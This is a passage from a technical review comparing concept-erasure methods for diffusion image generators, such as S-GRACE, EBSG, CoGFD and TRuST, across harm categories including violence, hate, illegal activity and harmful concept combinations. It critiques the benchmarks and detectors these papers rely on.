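Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested erasure on four objects, two painters, nudity, violence and illegal activity. Each round of their method, S-GRACE, starts with a search for text vectors that still make the partly erased model draw the target concept. Training then changes the text encoder so that these vectors lead to something close in meaning that lacks the target. GPT-4 supplies sixteen keywords for things that often appear alongside the target, and the training keeps those intact.

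Each object and painter had 50 prompts. The unsafe targets had 142, 101 and 98 prompts from I2P, in the order of the table. Image classifiers served as detectors for objects and styles, NudeNet for nudity, and Q16 for violence and illegal activity. These are the detection rates on ordinary prompts, in percent:

| Target | Base model | ESD | S-GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 78 | 0 | 0 |
| Van Gogh | 80 | 4 | 0 |
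| Picasso | 70 | 6 | 0 |
| Parachute | 86 | 6 | 0 |
| Garbage truck | 84 | 6 | 0 |
| Church | 86 | 16 | 2 |
| Nudity | 92 | 14 | 2 |
| Violence | 43 | 27 | 7 |
| Illegal activity | 38 | 29 | 12 |

ESD removed 95 percent of Van Gogh images and 85 percent of nudity, but only 37 percent of violence and 23 percent of illegal activity. S-GRACE did much better, removing 84 percent of violence and 68 percent of illegal activity, but the concepts ranked in the same order. The gaps between easy and hard targets widen under adversarial prompts.

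Yin and colleagues trace the difference to the search step. For each target, they generated a picture from each of the 32 text vectors the search had found and computed the picture's CLIP score against a short description of the target. The average was 27.7 for nudity, 22.6 for violence and 20.8 for illegal activity. Van Gogh and the church also scored low, but only because the first two rounds had removed nearly everything and left little for the later rounds to find. Training can remove only what the search finds, and for violence and illegal activity the vectors missed the target in every round.

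The scores alone would not prove this, because "an image of illegal activity" describes no particular appearance, and even a photograph of a burglary might score low against it. But Yin and colleagues also inspected the pictures and found the same drift away from the target. They call completely erasing violence and illegal activity an open challenge.

The comparison also includes fewer erasure methods as the targets get harder, with eight for nudity, four for violence and three for illegal activity.

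### A table that points the other way

Cai and colleagues report results for all seven I2P categories, using the full set of prompts. Each figure is the percentage of pictures that the detector flagged as inappropriate. RECE is the closed-form method from Gong and colleagues, and the last column gives the results for Cai and colleagues' own method.

| Category | Base model | ESD | RECE | TRCE | Prototypes |
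|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 16.7 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Sexual content | 54.5 | 16.4 | 8.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Shocking content | 42.1 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 6.3 | 14.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 |

Here ESD removed about 84 percent of the flagged pictures for hate and violence, and 70 percent for sexual content. It barely reduced the number for illegal activity, as in the S-GRACE experiment. The two papers therefore report similar results for illegal activity but very different ones for violence, where ESD left 63 percent of the flagged pictures according to Yin and colleagues and 16 percent according to Cai and colleagues.

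Some of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Yin and colleagues used the small UnlearnDiff subsets of I2P, in which every nudity prompt has a high NudeNet score. That explains why the base model starts at 92 percent for nudity in their paper and at 55 percent for sexual content in the other. The prompts don't account for the disagreement on violence, where the base rates are nearly the same.

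The detectors also differ. Yin and colleagues measured nudity with NudeNet and violence with Q16, so part of the difference between the nudity and violence results could come from the detectors. Cai and colleagues' table lists Q16 for every category, including sexual content, which Q16's training images did not cover.

Base rates for the same prompts also vary. On the hate prompts, Gandikota and colleagues' rate for the base model was almost twice the figure in the table, though they also counted pictures that only NudeNet flagged. A low base rate leaves little room to measure an improvement. ESD's 16.7 percent for illegal activity is also close to Q16's false-alarm rate for hate in *UnsafeBench*, so most of the flagged pictures could be false alarms. But RECE, TRCE and the prototype method all scored below 7 percent with the same detector. Either they removed real illegal activity that ESD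 left, or they also changed harmless pictures enough to stop the false alarms.

For violence, the most likely explanation is how each ESD model was trained. Both teams took these ESD figures from earlier papers, and ESD's results depend heavily on which words it erases and how strongly.

### Thirteen methods with the same keywords

In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared thirteen methods, counting two versions of ESD and three strengths of Safe Latent Diffusion separately. They gave every method the same list of fourteen keywords, including "nudity", "blood", "weapons" and "distorted face". They generated pictures from I2P and three other prompt sets, and used a vision-language model as the detector.

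The two versions of ESD reduced unsafe pictures by 5 and 8 percent. Cai and colleagues report a reduction of 66 percent over all seven categories. In the thirteen-method comparison, the reduction was 26 percent for UCE, 34 percent for MACE, 71 percent for AdvUnlearn, and 92 percent for the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Chen and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning methods depend on settings chosen for one concept at a time. A result for "ESD on violence" therefore means little without the exact words and settings used.

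Chen and colleagues also erased nudity, violence and horror separately. Fine-tuning methods did worst on horror, which they attribute to its dependence on mood, atmosphere and symbols, whereas nudity and violence usually involve concrete things such as body parts or blood. Their results for each theme in a test with adversarial prompts fit this explanation fairly well. MACE removed 92 percent of both the nudity and the violence but 60 percent of the horror, and eleven of the thirteen methods removed less horror than violence. Violence was not always harder to remove than nudity, since concept ablation removed 39 percent of the violence and only 4 percent of the nudity.

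Chen and colleagues left out politically and legally sensitive topics, partly because detection is unreliable, so they have no results for hate or illegal activity. They did, however, test 500 prompts from the forum 4chan that a text classifier had rated as highly toxic. Human annotators found nudity, violence or horror in only 23 percent of the resulting pictures, the lowest share among the four prompt sets. Many of the prompts express an opinion without describing anything a model could draw, so hateful text is a poor test of whether a model produces hateful pictures.

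Chen and colleagues found the existing labels in I2P inconsistent enough that they labelled the pictures again, which also casts some doubt on every result by category.

### Sixteen prototypes in place of one name

Cai and colleagues designed their method for concepts that no single name covers. They start with 400 prompts that contain the target concept and pair each with a second prompt that keeps the scene but leaves the target out. In their example, "artistic nude silhouette" becomes "casual clothing", while the dressing room, the couple and the lighting stay. The base model generates four images for each prompt, using the same random seeds for both prompts in a pair so that the images differ as little as possible apart from the target.

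For each pair of prompts, Cai and colleagues subtract the CLIP vector of every picture without the target from that of every picture with it:

$$d=z_{\text{with target}}-z_{\text{without target}}$$

Ideally, $d$ contains only what the target added to the scene. With four pictures on each side, there are 16 differences per pair, or 6,400 per concept. The standard clustering algorithm k-means sorts these differences into groups, and the average of each group is a prototype.

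A diffusion model takes text as its input, so each prototype needs a text version. An optimiser adjusts a short string of artificial word vectors until CLIP's text encoder maps the string to nearly the same direction as the prototype. When a user enters a prompt, the program finds the most similar prototype. If the similarity passes a threshold, the sampler adds a third term to classifier-free guidance:

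$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{without}}+\alpha\,[\epsilon_{\text{with}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}]-\beta\,[\epsilon_{\text{prototype}}-\epsilon_{\text{without}}]$$

The new term pushes the picture away from the prototype with strength $\beta$. If no prototype is similar enough, generation runs as usual.

In the earlier illustration with perpendicular forms, this would give each form its own vector. Cai and colleagues use 16 prototypes for each harmful concept, two for a character such as Snoopy, and one for a painter's style. They tested from 1 to 128 prototypes on sexual and shocking content. Adding prototypes, up to 16, removed more of the target but made the pictures match their prompts less well. With more than 16, the pictures regained much of that match.

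Across all seven categories, the prototype method lowered the share of flagged pictures to 5.2 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for TRCE and 12.2 percent for ESD. For hate, however, ESD did slightly better, with 3.5 percent compared with 3.8 percent for the prototype method. Either hate needs fewer vectors than its variety suggests, or Q16 cannot detect the difference.

### What the prototypes contain

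Cai and colleagues interpreted the prototypes by comparing each one with every token in CLIP's vocabulary. The similarities are low, mostly below 0.2, so the nearest words are only a loose guide. As one would expect, violence has a prototype close to "bloody" and "gore", and others close to "riots" and "policeman". But it also has one near "stadiums" and "cheerleader", and another near "bartender" and "waitress".

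For illegal activity, five of the 16 prototypes concern graffiti and street art, and four concern locks, chains and doors. The rest cover drugs, gambling, smuggling, masks and stolen jewellery. This supports the idea that illegal activity has no distinctive appearance, because the clustering found things that tend to appear near crimes. Cai and colleagues attribute the graffiti to web captions that describe it as vandalism. Their 400 prompts could be another cause, because the clusters contain only what the model drew in response to them. A model that avoids these prototypes will tend to avoid murals, including those painted with permission.

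Harassment has prototypes near "laughter" and "smiles", which may reflect mockery but would also match many friendly scenes. The most worrying prototype is in the shocking category and is closest to "nollywood", "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth". Steering away from it could remove Black people from pictures that contain nothing shocking. The general quality scores that Cai and colleagues report would not show this.

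### Removing the harm or losing the picture

*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes EBSG, a method that also splits each category into parts, but people choose the parts. Each part, called a family, has a list of harmful phrases, a list of harmless replacements and some example pictures. The violence lists pair "blood splatter" with "clean scene" and "knife attack" with "handshake". A language model drafted the lists, and the researchers edited them lightly.

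During generation, EBSG first compares the direction in which the prompt is moving the picture with the direction for the whole category. Once the two are similar enough, attention maps locate the regions that match each family $f$, and the sampler adds

$$s\sum_f M_f\odot\big(d_f^{\text{safe}}-d_f^{\text{harm}}\big)$$

where $M_f$ is the map of matching regions, $d_f^{\text{harm}}$ and $d_f^{\text{safe}}$ are the directions towards the harmful and harmless phrases, and $s$ is the strength. The symbol $\odot$ means that the change applies region by region.

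The researchers tested each category on the 60 I2P prompts with the highest Q16 scores. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL rated each picture as safe, partly harmful, fully harmful or not relevant (the subject had disappeared). The table counts safe and partly harmful pictures as acceptable, as the researchers do. The figures for RECE and EBSG are the percentages of acceptable, fully harmful and irrelevant pictures. The last column shows how often human raters agreed with Qwen3-VL, based on about 40 pictures per category.

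| Category | Base model, fully harmful | RECE | EBSG | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 28 | 62 / 28 / 10 | 98 / 2 / 0 | 93% |
| Violence | 62 | 65 / 28 / 7 | 88 / 5 / 7 | 90% |
| Shocking content | 85 | 27 / 52 / 22 | 93 / 3 / 3 | 76% |
| Hate | 73 | 28 / 13 / 58 | 67 / 17 / 17 | 79% |
| Harassment | 73 | 30 / 52 / 18 | 63 / 15 / 22 | 70% |
| Self-harm | 55 | 38 / 35 / 27 | 58 / 28 / 13 | 82% |
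| Illegal activity | 65 | 13 / 2 / 85 | 47 / 15 / 38 | 88% |

RECE left only 2 percent of the illegal-activity pictures fully harmful, but 85 percent of the pictures had lost their subject. With a yes-or-no detector, this result would look like near-perfect erasure. The lost subjects may also explain RECE's low rate for illegal activity in Cai and colleagues' results, although those came from different prompts and a different detector.

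EBSG lost fewer pictures, but illegal activity was still its worst category, with fewer than half of the pictures acceptable. This may be partly because of how the pictures were rated. When nudity is removed, the judge can check whether a person remains, but it is much less clear what should remain of a scene that showed a drug deal. An ordinary street scene could count as safe or as irrelevant.

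The same experiment directly tested whether one vector is enough for a broad concept. When the researchers averaged all of a category's families into one direction, the share of acceptable pictures fell by 12 percentage points for self-harm, 10 for illegal activity, 8 for hate, 7 for harassment, 3 for violence and 2 for shocking content. It did not change for sexual content. The definition predicts roughly this pattern, except that violence needed separate directions less than expected. However, each category had only 60 prompts, so a drop of 10 points is only six pictures.

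EBSG also needed different settings for each category, with the strength $s$ ranging from 7.5 for self-harm to 30 for harassment. Erasing all seven categories at once barely changed the average share of acceptable pictures, which went from 73.6 to 73.1 percent. The share rose to 65 percent for illegal activity, perhaps because the lists for other categories covered some of it, and fell to 58 percent for hate.

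### How far success with nudity carries over

A paper can test thoroughly for nudity but very little for violence. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the image generator's internal activity as a few active features from a larger set. They look for features that are active when a prompt asks for nudity and inactive when a matching prompt doesn't, then fine-tune the generator to suppress them. On I2P, this reduced NudeNet's detections from 582 to 6.

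For violence, Jiang and colleagues show example pictures but give no detection rate. The features they selected respond to blood and injured body parts. Suppressing these features removed much of the blood and left the people and the scene largely unchanged. This is encouraging for bloodshed, but they show nothing comparable for gunfights or riots. They also suppressed the features while the model was running, so the example does not test the permanent weight change that is PEAK's main purpose.

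The five papers suggest that methods carry over to violence reasonably well if they are retuned and have either several targets or a good search step. S-GRACE removed 84 percent of violence, and EBSG left 5 percent of the pictures fully harmful. Most visible signs of violence are concrete, so they can be listed and replaced much as nudity can. The results for illegal activity are weaker. ESD barely reduced it in either comparison, S-GRACE did worst on it, and the methods with the lowest rates may have got them by losing the subject of the picture.

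### Hate and its visible signs

Only two of these papers measure hate. The prototype method reduced the share of flagged pictures from 21.2 to 3.8 percent, and EBSG reduced the share of fully harmful ones from 73 to 17 percent. At face value, hate looks almost as easy to erase as violence.

But erasing only "nudity" with ESD had also lowered the share of images flagged on the hate prompts, so a good part of what the detectors flagged there was probably not hate.

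EBSG's judge is more specific than Q16, but the 60 prompts whose results it assessed were selected using Q16 scores. Hateful pictures that Q16 misses were therefore less likely to be tested. One of EBSG's three example families for hate, "dark/grotesque depiction", could describe many horror pictures that express no hatred of anyone.

Both methods try to suppress signs of hate. EBSG's lists include hate symbols and dehumanising memes, and the prototypes include slogans on placards, runes, fire and graffiti. If the sign is a swastika, removing it may be all a developer wants. But a caricature made of ordinary facial features contains much less for the methods to match, and the lists would not include a symbol that a hate group adopted last month.

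Signs associated with hate also occur in harmless pictures. Three of the twelve hate prototypes that Cai and colleagues describe are close to American patriotic terms, including "ussoccer" and "patriotic". A prompt for soccer fans waving flags could trigger one of these, while an antisemitic caricature might not match any prototype.

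## Harms that come from a combination of harmless things

Compositional harm comes from combining elements that are each harmless alone. *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of kids drinking wine. Kids, drinking and wine are all harmless subjects for a picture, but a picture that combines them in this way shows underage drinking.

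A method built for single targets could prevent the picture by erasing any one of its three elements. But erasing "kids" would also stop the model from drawing a birthday party. Erasing "wine" would stop it from drawing a restaurant table, and the model could still draw kids drinking beer. Targeting the whole phrase "kids drink wine" isn't much better, because the phrase contains the words "kids" and "wine", and erasing it tends to erase those concepts too.

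Some illegal activity also combines legal acts, as when someone drinks and then drives. This may be part of why illegal activity was the hardest target for S-GRACE.

### Combinations and themes

Nie and colleagues write a combination $m$ as a conjunction of visual concepts,

$$m=c_1\wedge c_2\wedge\cdots\wedge c_k$$

where each $c_i$ is an object, an attribute or a style. A theme, such as underage drinking, is a label that many different combinations can fit. The task is to change the model so that it becomes much less likely to draw the theme, while staying nearly as good at drawing everything else. A conjunction lists what is in the picture but not who does what, so this one would also fit a family dinner at which only the parents drink the wine.

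Earlier work came close to formulating this problem, though Nie and colleagues describe themselves as the first to do so. *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), a benchmark of objects drawn in different painting styles, included a test of erasing one style-object pair. *Moderator* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets an administrator write a policy that combines an object, an action and a style. In their example, the model stops drawing Tom Hanks advertising McDonald's but still draws ordinary pictures of Tom Hanks. To apply a policy, the system generates the forbidden pictures, trains a copy of the model to draw them more readily, and moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction. In a test with 32 Stable Diffusion users, 65 percent failed to produce the forbidden content within 15 attempts.

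### How CoGFD works

Nie and colleagues' method, CoGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling), first identifies which combinations express the theme, then trains the model not to draw them.

Two GPT-4 agents do the first part. The Generator receives the theme and one combination, such as "kids drink wine". It splits the combination into its parts (kid, drink, wine) and proposes other combinations that mean the same or are special cases, such as "children consume wine" and "minor imbibes wine". It also lists equivalents and special cases for each part. The Reviewer checks the answer and asks for corrections. Here, the Generator had included "youth drinks beverage", which would cover lemonade, and changed it to "youth drinks alcoholic beverages" after the review. The program then picks one of the combinations as a new starting point and repeats the process. This produces a graph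 that links every combination to its equivalents and to its parts.

The second part fine-tunes the cross-attention layers. For a prompt $p$, the distance between the model in training and a frozen copy of the original is

$$D(p)=\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{early steps}}\lVert\epsilon_{\theta}(z_t,p,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,p,t)\rVert$$

where, as in ESD's formula, $\theta$ stands for the weights in training and $\theta^*$ for the frozen ones. For each combination $m$ that the program draws from the graph, with parts $c_1,\dots,c_k$, training minimises

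$$L=\alpha\,\exp\big(-D(m)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}D(c_i)\Big)$$

The first term shrinks as the prediction for the combination moves away from the original, while the second grows as the predictions for the parts move. Nie and colleagues set the weight $\alpha$, which balances the two terms, to 0.1.

This setting strongly protects the parts. Before training, all distances are zero and the loss is 1. Moving the combination away can lower the loss by at most 0.1, while the penalty for moving the parts has no upper limit. Once the parts have drifted by a total of about 0.11, the penalty outweighs the largest possible gain. As with ESD, the formula doesn't specify what the model should draw instead.

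The distance covers only the early steps of generation because that is when the main shapes form, while later steps add detail. Nie and colleagues tested this by training on different ranges of steps and measuring CLIP scores, multiplied by 100, for the erased combinations and for their parts:

| Version | Combination (lower is better) | Parts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
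| CoGFD, first quarter of the steps | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| CoGFD, last quarter of the steps | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| First quarter, no splitting into parts | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| First quarter, no equivalent combinations | 27.7 | 28.1 |

Training on the last steps hardly affected the combination. Without the graph, which splits the combination into parts, the method could not protect those parts and damaged them badly. So both the early steps and the graph seem to matter. But the test used harmless pairs of an object and a painting style from *UnlearnCanvas*, so the fall from 33.1 to 22.4 was not measured on underage drinking.

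### Erasing a pair and keeping its halves

Object-style pairs are convenient because trained classifiers can recognise both halves. Nie and colleagues combined ten objects with ten styles and erased the resulting 100 pairs one at a time. They trained each model until the classifiers found neither the object nor the style in its pictures of the erased pair. Then they prompted the model for other pairs that shared the object or the style. For example, a model trained to erase sketches of cats should still draw cats in other styles and sketches of other things.

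In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested their method, SAEParate, on the same benchmark. The table gives percentages from both papers. "Kept" means the classifier still recognised the shared object or style.

| Method | Nie and colleagues: objects kept | Styles kept | Kim and colleagues: pair removed | Objects kept | Styles kept |
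|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 | 91.4 | 14.7 | 4.9 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| Concept ablation | 80.9 | 71.8 | 47.9 | 56.4 | 10.1 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 68.7 |
| SalUn | 91.6 | 42.8 | 42.2 | 70.9 | 62.5 |
| CoGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 | – | – | – |
| SAEParate | – | – | 94.1 | 91.7 | 93.5 |

In the first paper, only CoGFD kept both halves of a pair more than 90 percent of the time. SalUn kept the objects almost as well but lost most of the styles, and FMN showed the reverse pattern to a lesser degree. Nie and colleagues infer that these methods remove a pair by erasing one half of it.

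The stopping rule is stricter than it needs to be, because a forbidden pair is gone as soon as either half is missing. If someone asks for a sketch of a cat and gets a watercolour of a cat, the erasure has worked and the picture is still of some use. The best response to "kids drink wine" might be a picture of kids with a glass of juice. Training until both halves disappear makes every method erase more than necessary, and probably hurts the cruder methods most.

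The results in the two halves of the table also differ widely. UCE kept 87 percent of the objects in one paper and 6 percent in the other, even though it had to remove its targets completely in the first and removed only 76 percent of them in the second. Different settings must account for much of this gap, so CoGFD's lead over the other methods is less certain than it appears from the first two columns. Kim and colleagues did not test CoGFD.

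Like PEAK, SAEParate finds features with a sparse autoencoder, but it suppresses them while the model runs instead of changing the weights. In an ordinary autoencoder, "dogs in cartoon style" and "flowers in cartoon style" share features, so switching off the features for cartoon dogs also damages pictures of cartoon flowers. SAEParate trains the autoencoder to give each pair of concepts its own pattern of features. The training makes the patterns for pictures of the same pair more alike and the patterns for different pairs less alike, especially when those pairs share a concept.

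Finding the features to suppress requires labelled examples, and Kim and colleagues used 80 prompts for each pair of concepts. That is practical for a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, but much less practical for underage drinking, where nobody has a complete list of the pairs.

Perfect results may be impossible in any case. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a lower limit on the damage to neighbouring concepts,

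$$\gamma\ge\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures how much of the target survives, $\gamma$ the damage to its neighbours, $\kappa$ how entangled the target is with them, and $L$ is a positive constant (not the loss above). If $\kappa$ is above zero, no method can have both $\varepsilon=0$ and $\gamma=0$. A combination is presumably always entangled with its parts to some degree. But the limit could be small in practice, and SAEParate's figures suggest that, at least for styles and objects, it leaves room for a fairly clean erasure.

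### Ten harmful themes

To test CoGFD on actual harms, Nie and colleagues built a dataset, HarmfulCmb, with ten themes and 100 combinations for each. GPT-4 wrote the combinations, and the researchers kept those that led Stable Diffusion to draw the theme. Five of the themes are minors drinking, smoking, driving, using weapons, and working. The others are drunk driving, weapons in schools, smoking while pregnant, Muslims with pork, and Muslims drinking alcohol.

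For each theme, every method was trained on one combination, such as "child drinking wine", and tested on the other 99, such as an underage teen with a cocktail. Each method generated five images for each test combination, or 495 per theme, and people judged whether each image showed the theme. CoGFD produced the fewest inappropriate images in all ten themes. Nie and colleagues' bar charts of the counts leave out the unmodified model, so it is hard to tell how much of each theme any of the methods removed.

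The comparison also favours CoGFD. All the methods started from the same combination, but CoGFD used GPT-4 to expand it into a graph, while the others received only the one phrase. UCE, for instance, accepts a list of targets and could have erased the same combinations. The experiment therefore shows that a longer list helps, but not that CoGFD's training objective removes a theme better than the other methods' objectives do. The evidence for the objective comes from the experiment with object-style pairs.

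Because GPT-4 wrote both the test combinations and the graph, they may resemble each other more than they resemble what real users type. For example, a person looking for pictures of underage drinking might use slang or describe a party.

The choice of themes is also open to question. A picture of a Muslim man with a pork dish is not harmful in itself. One of the test combinations is an elderly Muslim tasting pork for the first time, which could illustrate a short story. Some Muslims drink alcohol, and preventing a model from showing this enforces a rule about how members of one religion should behave. Such a picture can be an insult if someone makes it to mock a particular person or community, but the insult depends on how they use it. Even "pregnant woman smoking" could be for a health campaign. The themes about children and weapons are easier to defend, although "youth involved in manual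 labor" would cover a teenager helping on the family farm.

Nie and colleagues checked for general damage. On COCO captions, FID against real photographs rose only from 14.55 to 14.91, while ESD reached 15.21 and UCE reached 15.73. A more demanding test would use scenes close to the theme, such as children drinking milk, or adults drinking wine while children play nearby.

### Erasing without a graph

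In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) object that CoGFD protects only against the scenarios in its graph. They also criticise CoGFD for fine-tuning the entire model, though Nie and colleagues say they change only the cross-attention layers.

The paper's own method, TRuST, doesn't need a graph. It generates a picture from the target phrase and finds the cross-attention weights that most affect the CLIP score between the picture and the phrase. Training changes only those weights, and TRuST selects them again after every step because the set shifts as the model changes. For combinations, the objective makes the noise prediction less sensitive to the selected weights, and a second term keeps the model accurate on ordinary photographs.

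Mansi and colleagues erased up to four combinations at once: a boy holding a gun, a drunk person driving a car, a child drinking alcohol and a pregnant woman drinking alcohol. The CLIP score for the target fell from 31.3 to 19.3 when one combination was erased, and to 21.1 when all four were. Scores for other prompts stayed between 30.0 and 30.8. Their method, TRuST, needed 60 training steps, compared with 150 for CoGFD. A chart of CLIP scores also shows that TRuST erased the combinations more thoroughly and better preserved the individual concepts in them.

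These are good results, but TRuST uses the CLIP score to choose which weights to change, and its evaluation of combinations relies heavily on the same score. A method that optimises against CLIP could lower the score without reducing the harm as much, so human judgments like those for HarmfulCmb would be more convincing. The scores also don't show whether erasing "child drinking alcohol" covers a teenager with a cocktail, which is the problem CoGFD's graph was meant to solve.

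### An outside test

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested CoGFD in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, with no method of their own to promote. They consider HarmfulCmb too narrow for a systematic audit. Their benchmark, TwoHamsters, has about 20,000 prompts built around 51 pairs of harmless concepts, in six categories of risk. One pair is a syringe and white powder, which together suggest drug use. An image counts as harmful only if it contains both concepts and a purpose-built classifier classifies it as unsafe.

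Nine defences were tested on SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, using ten of the pairs and each method's default settings. These are the results for four of the defences, in percent. KSCU, another erasure method, did best at preventing harm.

| Model | Prompts with no harmful combination | Both target concepts drawn | Single concepts drawn | Other pairs drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
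| Base model | 22.8 | 81.3 | 95.9 | 88.5 |
| CoGFD | 37.6 | 69.6 | 95.4 | 74.5 |
| UCE | 38.6 | 65.7 | 93.1 | 70.2 |
| ESD | 39.9 | 66.9 | 93.3 | 71.9 |
| KSCU | 44.6 | 61.0 | 91.3 | 71.4 |

After erasure with CoGFD, 62 percent of the prompts still produced the harmful combination, compared with 77 percent before. ESD and UCE, which were not designed for combinations, were slightly better at removing it. CoGFD was better at preserving single concepts, which it left almost untouched, as expected from its objective.

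In the last column, CoGFD reduced the rate for unrelated pairs by 14 points, more than the 12 points for the pairs it was supposed to erase. If these figures are right, the training mainly made the model worse at putting two things in one picture. But the base model's 88.5 percent is hard to reconcile with the same paper's report that SDXL drew both concepts for only 76.8 percent of all the harmful prompts. Compared with that lower figure, CoGFD did hardly any damage to other pairs.

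Zhang and colleagues point out that most of these methods were developed for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so default settings may not suit SDXL. CoGFD could well do better after tuning. But the team that built both CoGFD and HarmfulCmb produced the method's results on that dataset, and its advantage over older methods did not hold on a new set of harms and a newer model.

### Better models make more harmful combinations

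Zhang and colleagues also tested ten generators without any erasure. Stable Diffusion 1.4 avoided the harmful combination for 58.5 percent of the prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 for 9.5 percent and FLUX.1 for only 1.6 percent. The older model avoided it mostly because it often failed to draw both concepts. It drew both for only 49 percent of the prompts, and about 85 percent of those results were harmful.

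The researchers kept only benchmark prompts from which FLUX.1 had drawn the right concepts, which partly explains its figure, but other recent models show the same pattern. Erasure researchers who test on version 1.4 are therefore using a model that often fails to produce compositional harm because it is not capable enough, and a method that looks sufficient there may not be sufficient on a newer generator.

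These images are also hard to detect. The original Stable Diffusion safety filter caught none of the harmful images from FLUX.1, and Q16 caught 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues then trained an existing image-safety classifier, MultiHeaded, on their data. Its recall rose from 21 to 91 percent when tested on pairs from its training set, but only to 68 percent on pairs it had not seen. The classifier had learned something general about harmful combinations, but much of what it learned was specific to the pairs in its training set.

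What belongs on such a list is also debatable. TwoHamsters treats a child in an arcade as underage gambling and milk with a banana as sexual innuendo. The prompts were written to bring out the harmful reading, and three annotators checked the images, with substantial agreement (0.73, where 1 is perfect). But most arcades are ordinary places for children, and milk and a banana can be breakfast, so a model that could no longer generate these combinations would fail many innocent requests.

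### Filtering one part out of the training data

Some companies have considered preventing the most serious compositional harm, child sexual abuse material, by removing one of its parts altogether, which would be an absurd remedy for underage drinking. US law defines this material as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. An image generator trained on separate pictures of children and of adult sexual content may be able to combine them, so removing known abuse images from the training data is not enough. Child-safety organisations therefore recommend keeping pictures of children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations.

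Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, examined whether such filtering works. They filtered out children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Since testing with the real material would be illegal and unethical, they used a harmless stand-in with the same structure, a child wearing glasses, and removed children from the training data but left glasses in. They trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two public datasets and had people judge whether the generated pictures showed a child wearing glasses.

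The best of more than 20 automated methods for detecting children in captioned images found 94 percent of the images with children. Filtering a dataset of the size that companies use with this method would still leave millions of such images in it. The method also wrongly flagged 35 percent of the images without children.

Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection when a company keeps the model on its own servers, and none when it publishes the weights, because other people can then train the missing concept back in. They found that such retraining works even for a concept entirely absent from the original training data. Filtering also had side effects. The model became worse at drawing playgrounds on one dataset and drew mothers as older women on both.

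Using glasses as a stand-in is a limitation, because they change a picture of a child far less than the actual harm would, and the test covered only pictures with faces. The real material could be much harder or easier to produce. The result for published weights probably depends less on the stand-in, since further training can generally add a concept to a model. Creţu and colleagues tested filtering on its own, but a company that runs a model behind its own interface would normally combine filtering with other safeguards.

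## Harms that lie in who does what to whom

A picture of a child drinking wine beside an adult has the same elements as a picture of an adult drinking wine beside a child, but only the first shows underage drinking. This is a relational harm, meaning one that depends on who does what to whom. A role-swap test can identify relational harm by keeping every element of the picture, changing the roles, and checking whether the harm goes away.

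Most of the usual targets of erasure do not depend on who does what to whom. A naked person is still naked in any role, and a swastika is still a swastika whoever carries it. If two men are fighting, the picture stays violent when they swap roles.

Whether a picture stays harmful can depend on which roles change. Suppose a man points a kitchen knife at a woman, and a loaf of bread lies on the table. The picture still shows a threat if the man and the woman trade places, but if he points the knife at the loaf instead, it shows him making lunch. So a harm counts as relational if at least one change of roles removes it.

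Whether a picture shows humiliation often depends on who is in which role. A picture of a pupil in a dunce's cap, with the teacher and the class laughing, is humiliating, but with the cap on the teacher it looks like a joke at a school fair. Subordination is less clear-cut. A picture of Black porters carrying a white man in a chair recalls colonial rule, and a picture with the roles swapped does not. But the swap matters only because viewers know the history, so part of that harm lies outside the picture.

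### What a conjunction leaves out

Both wine pictures satisfy the same conjunction, the form in which CoGFD describes its targets:

$$\text{child}\wedge\text{adult}\wedge\text{wine}\wedge\text{drinking}$$

A rule that uses nothing else must block both pictures or allow both. Adding more concepts doesn't help if both pictures contain them.

A relation needs ordered places, as in $\text{drinks}(\text{child},\text{wine})$ and $\text{drinks}(\text{adult},\text{wine})$. Treating "drinking child" as a single concept avoids this in principle, but the model and the detector still have to connect the drinking to the right person. The list of concepts also grows quickly, since ten kinds of people and twenty actions give 2,000 combinations of actor, action and person acted on.

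### Why roles are hard for image generators

In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention combines the prompt's vectors in a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on their order. Word order can therefore affect the picture only through what the CLIP text encoder has already put into each vector, so the vector for "child" has to differ between a prompt where the child drinks and one where the child watches. CLIP's training does little to enlarge that difference, because CLIP was trained to pick the right caption for a picture from a batch that will rarely contain both "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog".

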